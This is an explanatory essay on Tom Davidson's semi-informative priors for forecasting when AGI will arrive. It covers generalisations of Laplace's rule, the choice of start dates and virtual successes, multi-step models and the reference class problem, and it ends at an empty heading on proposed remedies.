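# Semi-informative priors and the choice of analogous research tasks in forecasting transformative AI

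## What a semi-informative prior is

A semi-informative prior is an estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, made without considering how capable AI systems have become. The forecaster calculates a probability for each future year from how long comparable research goals have taken, how much effort has gone into AI, and the fact that nobody has yet built AGI. The method comes from Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

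In Davidson's thought experiment, someone goes into isolation in 1956. Each year this person is told how many researchers are working on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether anyone has built AGI. Every year, the answer to the last question is no. The person gets no other news about AI, and so never learns that computers can beat chess champions or recognise speech. Davidson asks what probability this person should give, at the start of 2021, to AGI arriving by 2036 or by 2100.

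Most accounts date the field of AI to the Dartmouth conference of 1956. Its organisers started from the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, so something close to AGI was an aim from the beginning.

The isolated person still knows, for instance, that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year and that some succeed within a few decades. The length of the effort matters too. In the 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued that if people had tried and failed to build such systems for thousands of years, success in the next few decades would be unlikely. But people had been trying for only about 65 years, so the coming decades could contain a large share of all the effort ever made, and the problem might still prove fairly easy.

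### AGI and transformative AI

Davidson defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. A collection of narrower systems counts if together they can do these tasks.

Open Philanthropy's own planning used a different term, transformative AI, which Karnofsky (2016) defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Unlike AGI, transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities. Karnofsky described several ways the transition could happen. AI systems might do all the work of the scientists who develop a technology that drives the transition, or they might perform most of the jobs that people held in 2016 at about the cost of employing people. The transition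 might also come from surveillance or weapons that depend on AI.

Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charts six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, because readers tended to underestimate the scale of change the term implies. These measures changed far more after the Industrial Revolution than with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

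AGI would very probably be transformative, but AI could transform society without being general, for example by speeding up a few important sciences. The probability of AGI by a given date is therefore likely to somewhat underestimate the probability of transformative AI by then. Davidson forecasts AGI, which suits the method because AGI has been the goal of a research field and can be compared with the goals of other fields.

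### Priors, reference classes and the outside view

A prior is the probability a person assigns to a claim before considering further evidence. Karnofsky gives the example of a founder who announces that a new company will be the next Google. Very few start-ups become that successful, so a listener begins with a low probability and then asks what sets this company apart. The start-ups form a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to the one in question to help estimate its probability.

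The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called forecasting from such cases the "outside view". The inside view works from the details of the case. For AGI, that means asking which technical problems remain, how much computation it would take to train such a system, or how far today's systems fall short. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter summary of the work, Davidson considers both approaches worthwhile. An inside view draws on more information, but it requires judgements about a complicated process, and the forecaster may be wrong about which steps are necessary. An outside view avoids that mistake but doesn't use the extra information.

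This approach also requires choosing which past cases to compare, which is especially hard for AGI. Start-ups are numerous and resemble one another in obvious ways, but AGI has no close precedent, and Davidson acknowledges stretching Kahneman's term to cover looser analogies. AGI can be described as the goal of a scientific field, as a technology that would transform the economy, or as a problem that needs a deep insight to solve. Each description suggests a different set of past cases, and there is no reason to expect development times to be similar across those sets.

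Davidson uses four reference classes: ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field of science or engineering is explicitly trying to build; technologies that transformed work and society; other high-impact technologies that researchers are pursuing now; and notable mathematical conjectures. He gives the most weight to the first and the least to the last.

The method's name reflects this middling amount of information. Statisticians use "uninformative" priors to represent complete ignorance. Such a prior would give the same forecast for AGI as for building a ladder to the moon or touching a goat, two of Davidson's examples. A semi-informative prior adds information from common sense and the reference classes, but leaves out evidence about AI systems themselves. Strictly speaking, it is no longer a prior, because it already takes account of the failure to build AGI up to the end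 of 2020. It keeps the name because it is a starting point, which a forecaster can then revise using everything the isolated person did not hear.

### Which evidence counts

An appendix to the full report sets out where Davidson draws the line.

| The forecaster uses | The forecaster leaves out |
|---|---|
| The number of years since the field began | What AI systems can do and how they work |
| The number of AI researchers, past and projected | Trends in the performance of AI systems, and comparisons with humans |
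| The computing power that goes into developing AI systems, past and projected | Estimates of how much computing power AGI would require |
| The record of science and engineering in reaching ambitious goals | Estimates of what fraction of the way to AGI the field has come |
| The view of most experts that AGI is feasible in principle | The opinions of AI researchers about when it will arrive |
| The likelihood that AGI would have a massive effect on society | Comparisons between AI systems and the architecture of the brain |
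| Intuitions about which forecasts would be unreasonable | Physical limits and theorems from computer science |

An example of the last item in the left-hand column is Davidson's view that the chance of success in the next year should be lower after 500 years of failure than after 50. A forecast that broke this rule would look wrong regardless of the facts about AI.

The exclusions rule out even the modest claim, made in 2021, that AGI would not arrive before 2023 because the best systems were still some way off. Davidson accepts that the method therefore gives probabilities that are too high for the first few years of the forecast.

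In practice, some of the excluded evidence still affects the prior. Researchers' opinions about timing are not supposed to count, yet Davidson treats AGI as an ambitious but feasible goal partly because many experts think it may be possible within a few decades. The word "serious" raises a similar problem. A note to the full report mentions the objection that AI in 1956 was a nascent branch of computer science that might have turned out to be a passing fad, and people learned only later that it would last. Both pieces of evidence probably raise the estimate, since they help to place AGI among the goals that research fields tend to reach. Excluded evidence also enters through computing power, because part of the calculation uses estimates of the computation in a human lifetime and in the evolution of the brain, on the grounds that these would have been natural yardsticks even in 1956.

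The approach can also be used outside AI. Davidson suggests that one could, in principle, use it to forecast when the United States might cease to be the strongest power. It requires deep uncertainty about how hard or how likely the event is, and it fails when the admissible evidence already points to a date. It would therefore be unsuitable for forecasting the date of the next British election, which has a legal deadline, or the completion of a project when many near-identical projects all took about the same time.

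### Why Open Philanthropy wanted such an estimate

Open Philanthropy funds work on the risks of advanced AI, and the urgency of that work depends partly on when such AI might appear. In May 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% probability of transformative AI within twenty years, and wrote that this belief was important to prioritizing the subject. Karnofsky based the estimate largely on undocumented conversations, including many with a few technical advisers, and did not expect it to persuade outsiders. Davidson used the same end date, 2036, so that readers could compare the two estimates.

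By then the organisation had a much more detailed forecast, a draft report on what she called biological anchors that Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had posted in September 2020. Cotra used the human brain and other biological quantities to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, and then estimated when someone could afford that much. Her later post *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* gave the result as roughly a 15% probability of transformative AI by 2036 and 50% by about 2050.

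This is an inside-view forecast. As Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains, it roughly assumes that computation for training is the main bottleneck. If that assumption is wrong, its dates will be wrong too. Davidson's report took a second approach that didn't need the assumption, so it provided a partial check on the first.

The check is only partial because the two reports share some material. When Davidson measures effort in computing power, he takes the forecasts of its future cost and the figure for the computation in evolution from Cotra's draft. Agreement between the reports on those points would be weak evidence. Davidson's analysis that counts calendar years and relies on past cases uses nothing from Cotra, so it is the more independent test.

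Karnofsky also used the results to judge the burden of proof for forecasts of transformative AI within decades. If a method that ignores all progress in AI already gives such an event a fair probability, the forecast needs less evidence than it would if it were as outlandish as many people feel it is. Karnofsky's own estimates at the time were above 10% by 2036 and about two-thirds by 2100, and he described Davidson's as lower "but not much lower". That is fair for 2036, but Davidson's central figure for 2100 was 20%, less than a third of Karnofsky's. Their milestones differed (Karnofsky was forecasting AI that could automate scientific and technological progress), but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

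### The results in 2021

The table shows Davidson's probabilities of AGI, given that nobody had built it by the end of 2020. Karnofsky reported the figures for 2060 from the same work.

| AGI by the end of | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| 2060 | 3% | 13% | 25% |
| 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

These numbers date from 2021 and depend on what Davidson then expected about the growth of AI research and of spending on computation. They are of interest now as an example of what the method produces, not as a current forecast. Using the reference classes alone, and assuming that AI was growing like a typical research field, Davidson had reached a central estimate of 4% by 2036. Much of the rise to 8% came from accounting for the unusually fast growth in researchers and computing power.

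Davidson describes the probabilities as "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances". The 8% is a judgement about how confident a person ought to be given only the evidence the method allows, rather than a feature of the world like the rate at which a radioactive element decays. Someone who also knew what AI systems could do might reasonably reach a very different probability without contradicting the 8%.

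Davidson's ranges reflect the inputs he found plausible, not sampling error. He reached the low estimate by choosing cautious values for several inputs at once, and the high estimate by choosing generous values for several at once, so both are fairly extreme by his own account. But he warned that other authors would have made different judgements and arrived at somewhat different probabilities. Epoch AI traced such differences mainly to the choice of reference classes, which "makes a really big difference to the final conclusions". Davidson published an interactive tool alongside the report so that readers could enter their own values and see the results.

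## How years without success change the estimate

Each year, the isolated person in the thought experiment learns that nobody has built AGI and should slightly lower their estimate of the chance of success in the following year. Ten years of failure should lower the estimate a lot for someone who expected AGI to take a few years, but very little for someone who expected it to take centuries. Davidson's formula for this adjustment generalises Laplace's rule of succession, a much older formula that works badly for AI.

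### Laplace's rule and the sunrise problem

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked what probability someone should give to a sunrise tomorrow if they know nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far. Three sunrises do not justify certainty about a fourth, but the simplest estimate, the fraction of past days on which the sun rose, would already be 100%.

Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown probability of success, p. Before any observations, he took every value of p between 0 and 1 to be equally likely, so that p had the same chance of lying between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.50 and 0.51. Updating on the record with Bayes' theorem then gives:

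probability that the next trial succeeds = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

The effect is the same as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure. The probability of a sunrise is 1/2 on the first day, 2/3 after one sunrise and 3/4 after two. According to *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, Laplace assumed the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years and calculated odds of about 1.8 million to one that it would rise again. The entry adds that the rule assumes complete ignorance about p. Anyone who knows why the sun rises has no reason to consider all values of p equally likely, and even in Laplace's time "always" and "never" were more plausible than most values in between.

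### Two faults in applying the rule to AI

To apply the rule to AI, let each calendar year be a trial and let success mean AGI. Counting from the end of 1956, there had been 64 trials by the end of 2020, all of them failures. The rule gives a probability of (0 + 1)/(64 + 2), or 1/66, for 2021. If 2021 also fails, the probability for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is:

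65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 0.80

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving only the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 20%.

Applied to 1956, the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. These probabilities are too high, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. The Jeffreys prior, another standard uninformative prior, still gives 82% within ten years. Davidson argues that this early optimism also inflates the later estimates, since a forecaster who started with a more sensible probability for the first year would end up with a lower one for 2036.

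Under Laplace's rule, something that has lasted X years should last roughly another X. Davidson applies this to a building that has stood for a month. The rule implies that it will stand for only about another month, which is absurd because most buildings stand for decades. The building's age matters much less than what people already know about buildings. The rule becomes reasonable only when something has lasted far longer than anyone expected.

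The other fault is that the early predictions depend on the length chosen for a trial. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is 91% with one-year trials, 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials, and nothing about AI research favours one length over another. The choice can matter a lot when the record is short, but it hardly matters after 64 years of failure, when the chance of AGI by 2036 is 19.8% with yearly trials and 20.0% with monthly ones.

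*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates how the choice of trial length affects estimates from Laplace's rule, using two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%. They disagree because, before seeing any data, the first gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2 and the second gave it 1/11. These starting probabilities differ because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, whatever its length.

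### The general updating rule

Davidson replaces Laplace's assumption that all values of p are equally likely with a beta distribution, which belongs to a standard family of probability distributions for an unknown quantity between 0 and 1. Its shape depends on two numbers, v and w, which act as counts of imaginary successes and failures. The density at p is proportional to p^(v−1) × (1−p)^(w−1), and the average value of p is v/(v + w). Laplace's rule is the case where v and w are both 1.

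Updating a beta distribution on n real failures gives another beta distribution, with w + n in place of w. The probability that the next trial succeeds is therefore v/(v + w + n).

Now write the first-trial probability, v/(v + w), as 1/N. It follows that v + w = vN, and the formula becomes:

next-trial probability = 1/(N + n/v)

N reflects how hard the goal looked before anyone tried, and n/v is what the failures have added, where v is the number of virtual successes. Each failure adds 1 to the denominator when v is 1, but adds 2 when v is 0.5, so the estimate falls faster.

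Statisticians had used beta distributions to generalise Laplace's rule long before 2021. Davidson's contribution was to treat the start date and the definition of a trial as further choices, and to set N by looking at past cases. Setting N this way also removes the dependence on units. If a forecaster sets the chance of AGI in the first twenty years at 10%, switching from yearly to monthly trials lowers the first-trial probability but leaves the forecast almost unchanged.

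With v = 1, the chance of success over several trials has a simple form. After n failures, the next trial fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the one after that with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. The terms cancel as before, and the chance that m trials all fail is (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m). Subtracting this from 1 gives:

chance of success in the next m trials = m/(N − 1 + n + m)

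Davidson's central value for N is 300. With 64 failures and sixteen years to go, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%. (Epoch AI's explanation gives 4% as the first-trial probability itself, which is a slip. The first-trial probability is 1/300, or about 0.3%.)

### How much 64 failures matter

The table applies the formula, with v = 1, to several first-trial probabilities. The third column gives the chance of success in a field's first sixteen years, and the last gives the chance for 2021 to 2036, after 64 failures.

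| First-trial probability | Probability for 2021, after 64 failures | Sixteen years, no earlier failures | Sixteen years, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/66 | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 1/114 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Years without success sharply lower the forecasts of people who began as optimists but barely change those of people who began as pessimists. Davidson uses this against the common argument that AGI is very unlikely to arrive soon because people have long tried and failed to build it. In this framework, the record of failure cannot by itself justify a probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. A forecaster who gives 1% must have thought AGI extremely hard from the start or be relying on evidence that the method leaves out.

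With v = 1, the formula's chance of success reaches 50% after N − 1 trials. For N = 300, a forecaster in 1956 would have given an even chance of AGI by 2255. After 64 failures, the halfway point is another 363 years away, in 2383. The distribution also has a long tail. Seen from 1956, there is a 20% chance that AGI takes more than 1,200 years and a 3% chance that it takes more than 10,000. The formula gives no probability to AGI being impossible, because any constant chance above zero eventually leads to success, so Davidson has to add that possibility separately.

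### A ceiling on the forecast

A first-trial probability cannot be higher than 1, so N cannot be lower than 1. Setting N = 1 in the formula gives the highest forecast it can produce:

m/(n + m) = 16/(64 + 16) = 20%

With a 1956 start and one virtual success, the probability of AGI by 2036 cannot exceed 20%, whatever the first-trial probability. Laplace's rule, which sets the first-trial probability at 50%, gives 19.8%. By the end of 2020, someone who was nearly certain in 1956 that AGI would arrive within a year would therefore have much the same forecast as someone who had put the chance at 50%.

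The ceiling depends on the start date and the number of virtual successes, v. Starting the count at the end of 2000 leaves only 20 failures and raises the ceiling to 16/36, or about 44%. If the count begins in 1956 but v is 0.5, the ceiling falls to about 11%. A good approximation for any v is 1 − (n/(n + m))^v, which is 1 − √0.8 in the last case.

The ceiling limits how far an optimistic set of past cases can raise the forecast, but a pessimistic set can still lower it almost to zero. The ceiling assumes that every calendar year counts equally. Forecasts that define trials by research effort or computing power can exceed it, because the coming years can then contain more trials than past ones.

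### Forecasting from elapsed time alone

Two related methods do without past cases altogether. Sevilla and Erdil wanted a version of Laplace's rule that would give the same answer in any unit of time. For an event that has not happened in T years, they put the chance that it will not happen in the next t years at:

1/(1 + t/T)

For AI at the end of 2020, T is 64 and t is 16. The chance of no AGI by 2036 is 1/1.25, or 80%, which leaves 20% for AGI, exactly the ceiling. One way to derive the formula is to divide the past into smaller and smaller trials and apply Laplace's rule to them. The first trial has a 50% chance of success however short it is, so the rule starts out extremely optimistic, and only the time that passes without success lowers the estimate.

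Sevilla and Erdil first considered a prior that stays the same whenever the unit of time changes. Its density is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the average rate at which the event happens. But if the event has never happened, this prior gives it no chance of ever happening, so they add one virtual success. They acknowledge that this makes very low rates artificially unlikely, and that the rule gives "poor guidance" when there is good reason to expect a long wait. For those cases they recommend using background information to choose a better prior, citing Davidson's work as an example.

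*Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) had earlier proposed a Pareto distribution, which puts much of its probability on short waits but also has a very long tail. It justified this choice by dimensional analysis, a connection to stable distributions, and Laplace's rule. It forecast when people will have a clear idea of how much more progress AGI requires, a point that comes before AGI itself. *New Paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) announcement of the work, quotes a practical conclusion that people should put much more emphasis on short-term strategies under a Pareto distribution than under a less skewed distribution with the same median.

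Under a Pareto distribution, the chance of success before the elapsed time doubles is the same however much time has passed. Success in the next 30 years after 30 years of failure is as likely as success in the next year after one year of failure. Davidson objects that success in the second year should be much less likely, because people had reason to expect a hard problem before they started. He accepts the property for very long records of failure. His own rules come to resemble a Pareto distribution once n/v is much larger than N, but for N = 300 and v = 1 that would take thousands of years of failure. After 64 years, the estimate still depends mostly on the initial judgement about difficulty, and leaving that judgement out, as these two methods do, changes the answer greatly.

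### Choosing the number of virtual successes

The number of virtual successes determines how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. Davidson tested values from 0.1 to 10. The second column of the table shows what a first-trial probability of 1/100 becomes after 100 failures, and the others give the chance of AGI by 2036, assuming a start date of 1956.

| Virtual successes | 1/100 after 100 failures | By 2036, first trial 1/100 | By 2036, first trial 1/300 | By 2036, first trial 1/1000 |
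|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/1100 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.93% |
| 0.5 | 1/300 | 6.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 1/200 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 1/150 | 11% | 4.7% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1/110 | 14% | 5.1% | 1.6% |

Davidson chose between these values by asking which adjustments seemed reasonable. With v = 0.1, fifty failures reduce 1/100 to 1/600, which seems too large a drop because fifty failures in a row are unsurprising when the yearly chance is 1/100. A drop that large would make sense only if people knew beforehand that AGI had to be either very easy or very hard. With v = 10, a hundred failures reduce 1/100 only to 1/110, which seems too little because a run that long has only about a 37% chance at a constant 1/100. He settled on a range of 0.5 to 1 and mostly used 1, partly because it makes the halfway point easy to calculate.

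Sevilla and Erdil call the choice of how many virtual successes to use "less well motivated" than the rest of the method and want a more rigorous treatment. Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two of the academics who reviewed Davidson's report, suggested a way to base the number on the past cases. If AGI clearly belongs to one reference class, and the goals in that class were about equally hard, the forecaster can be confident about AGI's difficulty and should use more virtual successes. If AGI has looser links to several classes, and difficulty varies both between and within them, the forecaster should use fewer. On this approach, the spread of the past cases matters as well as their average. AGI looks much more like the second situation, which favors using 0.5 virtual successes rather than the 1 that Davidson used for most of his figures.

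Using 0.5 virtual successes instead of 1 makes little difference to the chance of AGI by 2036 unless the first-trial probability is fairly high. Raising the first-trial probability to compensate can make the difference smaller still. Suppose a forecaster believes that AGI had roughly an even chance of arriving in the first hundred years. With 1 virtual success, this belief corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/100 and gives an 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. With 0.5, the first-trial probability is closer to 1/50 and the chance is about 8.0%. The choice matters more over longer periods. If the first-trial probability stays at 1/100, moving from 1 virtual success to 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%.

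### When to start counting failures

The start date should be a time before which the absence of AGI says little about later prospects. The founding of the field in 1956 is the natural choice, but Davidson also tested four others:

- 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable with that of a human brain.
- 1945, which he gives as the date of the first digital computer.
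- 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols.
- 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work, and AGI would automate all of it.

The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 for each date, with one virtual success.

| Start date | First trial 1/50 | First trial 1/100 | First trial 1/300 | First trial 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
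| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

The late start matters most when the first-trial probability is high, because it removes 44 failures that would have lowered a high estimate considerably. The argument for starting late is that AGI may have been impossible to build without enough computing power, in which case the earlier failures are weak evidence of how hard the remaining problem is.

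The last row is misleading because it treats a year in the Bronze Age as an opportunity equal to a year in the twentieth century, although technology now advances far faster. Davidson corrects for this by giving each year a weight, with the average year from 1956 to 2020 counting as one trial. He tries weighting years by world population, by world economic growth, and by growth in French output per person, which he uses as a rough measure of technological progress. The almost 7,000 years before 1956 then count as 168, 220 or 139 trials respectively. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 3% under all three weightings. Even Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2 gives only 5% to 7%.

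With v = 1, N and n appear in the formula only as a sum, so an earlier start has exactly the same effect as a lower first-trial probability in 1956. Adding 168 earlier failures to N = 300 is equivalent to starting in 1956 with N = 468. A forecaster who thinks that earlier attempts at automation are relevant can therefore keep the 1956 start and choose a larger N. Using both an earlier start and a larger N to account for those attempts would count the same evidence twice.

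### Whether research is a series of equal chances

All these calculations assume that the true chance of success, p, is the same in every trial, even though the forecaster's estimate of it falls as failures accumulate. In research, the chance changes because people build on earlier results, and a project that needs several advances has almost no chance of finishing in its first year. A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that improving technology presumably makes AGI more likely over time. Under the general rule, by contrast, the single most likely year for AGI, as seen from 1956, was 1957.

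Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic and that AGI was more likely in 1970 than in 1957. He discussed the point at length in his response to Hájek and Strasser's review, and he gives three replies in the report.

One adjustment is to start counting the years without success in 1966, on the assumption that AI research had no chance of success in its first ten years. Davidson does not find this fully satisfactory, because the chance would have risen gradually rather than jumping from zero in a particular year.

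Another reply is that the trials need not be taken literally. The beta distribution and the assumption of repeated trials together give a beta-geometric distribution over the total number of years that AGI will take, and a forecaster can adopt that distribution directly without believing in the trials. Davidson thinks that switching to another reasonable distribution would change the 2036 figure by less than a factor of two, provided the forecaster kept the same views about how hard AGI looked at the start and how much to learn from failure. The exception would be a distribution that made 2020 to 2036 a special period, and he sees no basis for that in the permitted evidence. He describes the argument as inconclusive and lists several distributions, including the log-normal and the gamma, that he had not examined properly.

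The remaining reply is to model the steps explicitly. In one version, AGI requires several independent tasks, each with its own first-trial probability and its own updating. Take two tasks, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100. Each has about a 50% chance of completion within a hundred years, so the chance of completing both is about 25%, the same as for a single goal with a first-trial probability of 1/300. By the end of 2020 the chance that both are complete is 15.4%, and by the end of 2036 it is 20.0%. Given that at least one was unfinished at the end of 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is:

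(20.0 − 15.4)/(100 − 15.4) = 5.4%

The single-goal rule gives 4.2%. The table shows Davidson's results for other cases, all of which assume the same probability of AGI in the first hundred years.

| Tasks required | First trial 1/50 (single goal) | First trial 1/300 (single goal) | First trial 1/1000 (single goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| Two | 14% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 15% | 6.9% | 2.9% |

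Adding tasks raises the forecast in these cases because extra tasks make success in the early decades less likely. If the hundred-year total stays the same, more of the probability must fall in the later decades, including the period up to 2036.

Davidson also simulated a version in which researchers must complete the steps in order, with at most one step per year. The yearly chance of success stays low for longer and is higher later on. With ten steps, it overtakes the yearly chance under the single-goal rule after about fifty years, and the two then stay within roughly a factor of two of each other.

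This agreement depends on two conditions, the first of which is that the hundred-year probability is held fixed. Someone who thinks that AGI needs many separate breakthroughs would probably lower that probability, which would also lower the 2036 forecast. Davidson replies that his choice of 1/300 already allows for this, since the past projects he used for comparison also had many parts. He describes how a forecaster could reach a very low figure by starting from a first-trial probability of 1/1000, assuming 100 tasks, and holding fixed the probability over the first 500 years instead of the first hundred. AGI within a century would then be almost impossible. He thinks it is reasonable to give this view some weight, but unreasonable to be confident in it.

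The other condition is ignorance about how many tasks remain. The models use only the fact that at least one was unfinished in 2020, so researchers may have been one step away. The probability of AGI falls steeply if a forecaster knows that several independent tasks remain. Even with Laplace's generous first-trial probability of 1/2 for each task and 64 years of failure on all of them, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% with one task left, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. These figures are the same whether researchers have completed no other tasks or 997, because the model assumes that success on one task is not evidence about the difficulty of another. Davidson calls this assumption aggressive. The calculation also requires knowing what AI systems still cannot do, and a semi-informative prior excludes that evidence.

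## Turning past cases into a yearly probability

The updating formula starts from the first-trial probability, which Davidson considers the most important input and the hardest to pin down. The history of AI offers only a run of failures, so he turns to other goals and proceeds in three steps:

1. List reference classes that might indicate how hard AGI is.
2. Use data and intuition about each class to estimate the first-trial probability, or to set an upper or lower limit on it.
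3. Weight the results by the relevance of each class and combine them, either with a formula or informally.

Davidson illustrates the steps with invented numbers. Suppose researchers solve 25% of hard computer science problems within twenty years. If AGI is such a problem, its first-trial probability should be about 1/61. Suppose also that technologies with as much effect on automation as AGI appear less than once a century, which puts the probability below 1/100, and that research fields have more than a 5% chance of reaching an ambitious goal within fifty years, which puts the probability above roughly 1/950. AGI looks more like a large collection of computer science problems than a single one, so someone might give that comparison little weight and settle on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. Davidson favours the same range for AGI after looking at real cases.

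### From a success rate to a first-trial probability

With one virtual success, the chance of reaching a goal within its first T years is T/(N − 1 + T), where 1/N is the first-trial probability. If a share s of similar goals succeed within T years, the forecaster sets this chance equal to s and solves for N:

N = 1 + T(1 − s)/s

For the computer science problems, s is 0.25 and T is 20, so N = 1 + 20 × 0.75/0.25 = 61. A 5% success rate over fifty years gives N = 1 + 50 × 0.95/0.05 = 951.

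Assuming a known, constant chance each year would give slightly lower probabilities than these, about 1/70 and 1/975. The estimate has to start higher because each failure then lowers it. With 0.5 virtual successes, the first example requires a starting value of about 1/53.

The conversion is sensitive to individual cases when successes are rare. If researchers reached one of twenty goals within fifty years, the success rate is 5% and N is 951. One more success would raise the rate to 10% and cut N to 451. If they had reached ten, an eleventh would only lower N from 51 to 42. A low first-trial probability can therefore depend on whether one borderline case counts as a success.

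The formula also matches the record at only one point. An N of 61 implies that researchers solve half of the problems within 60 years and 62.5% within a century. If they had actually solved half within 60 years and nearly all within a century, no value of N would fit both facts, and the forecaster would have to decide which mattered more.

### What different kinds of data can support

Few records give a clear success rate. Each of Davidson's four reference classes supplies a different kind of evidence, and only one comes close to giving s directly.

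For the ambitious goals of research fields, he has a list of successes and the time each took. The list leaves out goals researchers never reached, so it gives a value for T but not for s. Suppose the median success took fifty years. If every goal in the class eventually succeeds, then half succeed within fifty years and N is 51. If only half ever succeed, the share within fifty years falls to 25% and N rises to 151. If a tenth succeed, N is 951. The same durations are compatible with all three values, so the forecaster has to judge how many failures are missing.

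A list that includes failures and unfinished cases avoids this problem, as long as its compiler did not choose goals based on their outcomes. The data on mathematical conjectures come closest to such a list. A goal set ten years ago cannot yet count as a fifty-year failure, however. One solution is to add up the years that each goal stayed open, whether or not it was solved, and divide the number of successes by that total. Five successes in 1,000 such years would give an average chance of 1/200 a year. If the goals vary a lot in difficulty, this average understates the chance of success in the first year, because the easy goals drop out early while the hard ones keep adding years.

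For technologies that transformed society, there is no list of attempts, only a count of how often such technologies have appeared. That frequency is already a yearly probability. But it covers every transformative technology, and AGI is just one of them, so it can only set an upper limit on the yearly probability of AGI. The limit is imprecise when the count is one or two.

The last kind of evidence is a judgement about how many successes to expect in total. Suppose researchers are pursuing twenty transformative technologies, and a forecaster expects at most one to arrive in the next decade. That is at most one success in 200 technology-years, so the average yearly chance per technology cannot exceed 1/200. AGI could still have a higher chance if some of the other technologies had lower ones. The limit applies to the current chance, which is lower than the first-trial probability if the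 field has been failing for some time. With one virtual success, a field that began at 1/100 has a chance of 1/200 after a century of failure.

A commenter on *Report on Semi-Informative Priors for AI timelines*, a forum post that introduced Davidson's work, pointed out that the same prior should apply to other technologies in the same classes, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead. Anyone who finds the probabilities too high for these technologies needs either a reason to treat AGI differently or a lower first-trial probability for all of them.

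The classes are also too coarse to reflect small changes in the goal. Davidson defines them with words like "ambitious" and "serious", and he concedes that he would probably make the same judgements for a slightly easier or harder version of AGI.

### The reference class problem

The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics could be true, but they support opposite advice for an English patient with tuberculosis. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, called this the problem of the reference class. Any single case belongs to many groups with different success rates, and the rates alone don't show which group to use.

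AGI is both an ambitious goal of a research field and a technology that would transform society. Research fields may often reach their ambitious goals within decades, while technologies that transform society may appear only once in thousands of years. These two records are compatible, but the forecaster needs the success rate for goals that belong to both groups, and hardly any such goals exist.

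Philosophers have usually treated the problem as an objection to frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within some group. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it also affects the main rival views, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. A theory can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but then it offers no guidance on what to believe. If it requires beliefs to fit the evidence, someone has to decide which group's record they should fit. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise concludes that the real difficulty is working out which objective considerations should constrain a person's degrees of belief. Davidson therefore still faces the problem, even though he describes his probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief.

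Hájek's partial answer is to treat every probability as conditional. AGI has one probability given that it is the goal of a research field and another given that it would transform society, and neither is a mistaken estimate of a single true value. This removes the apparent contradiction, but Hájek accepts that it does not settle which probability a person should act on.

### Proposed remedies

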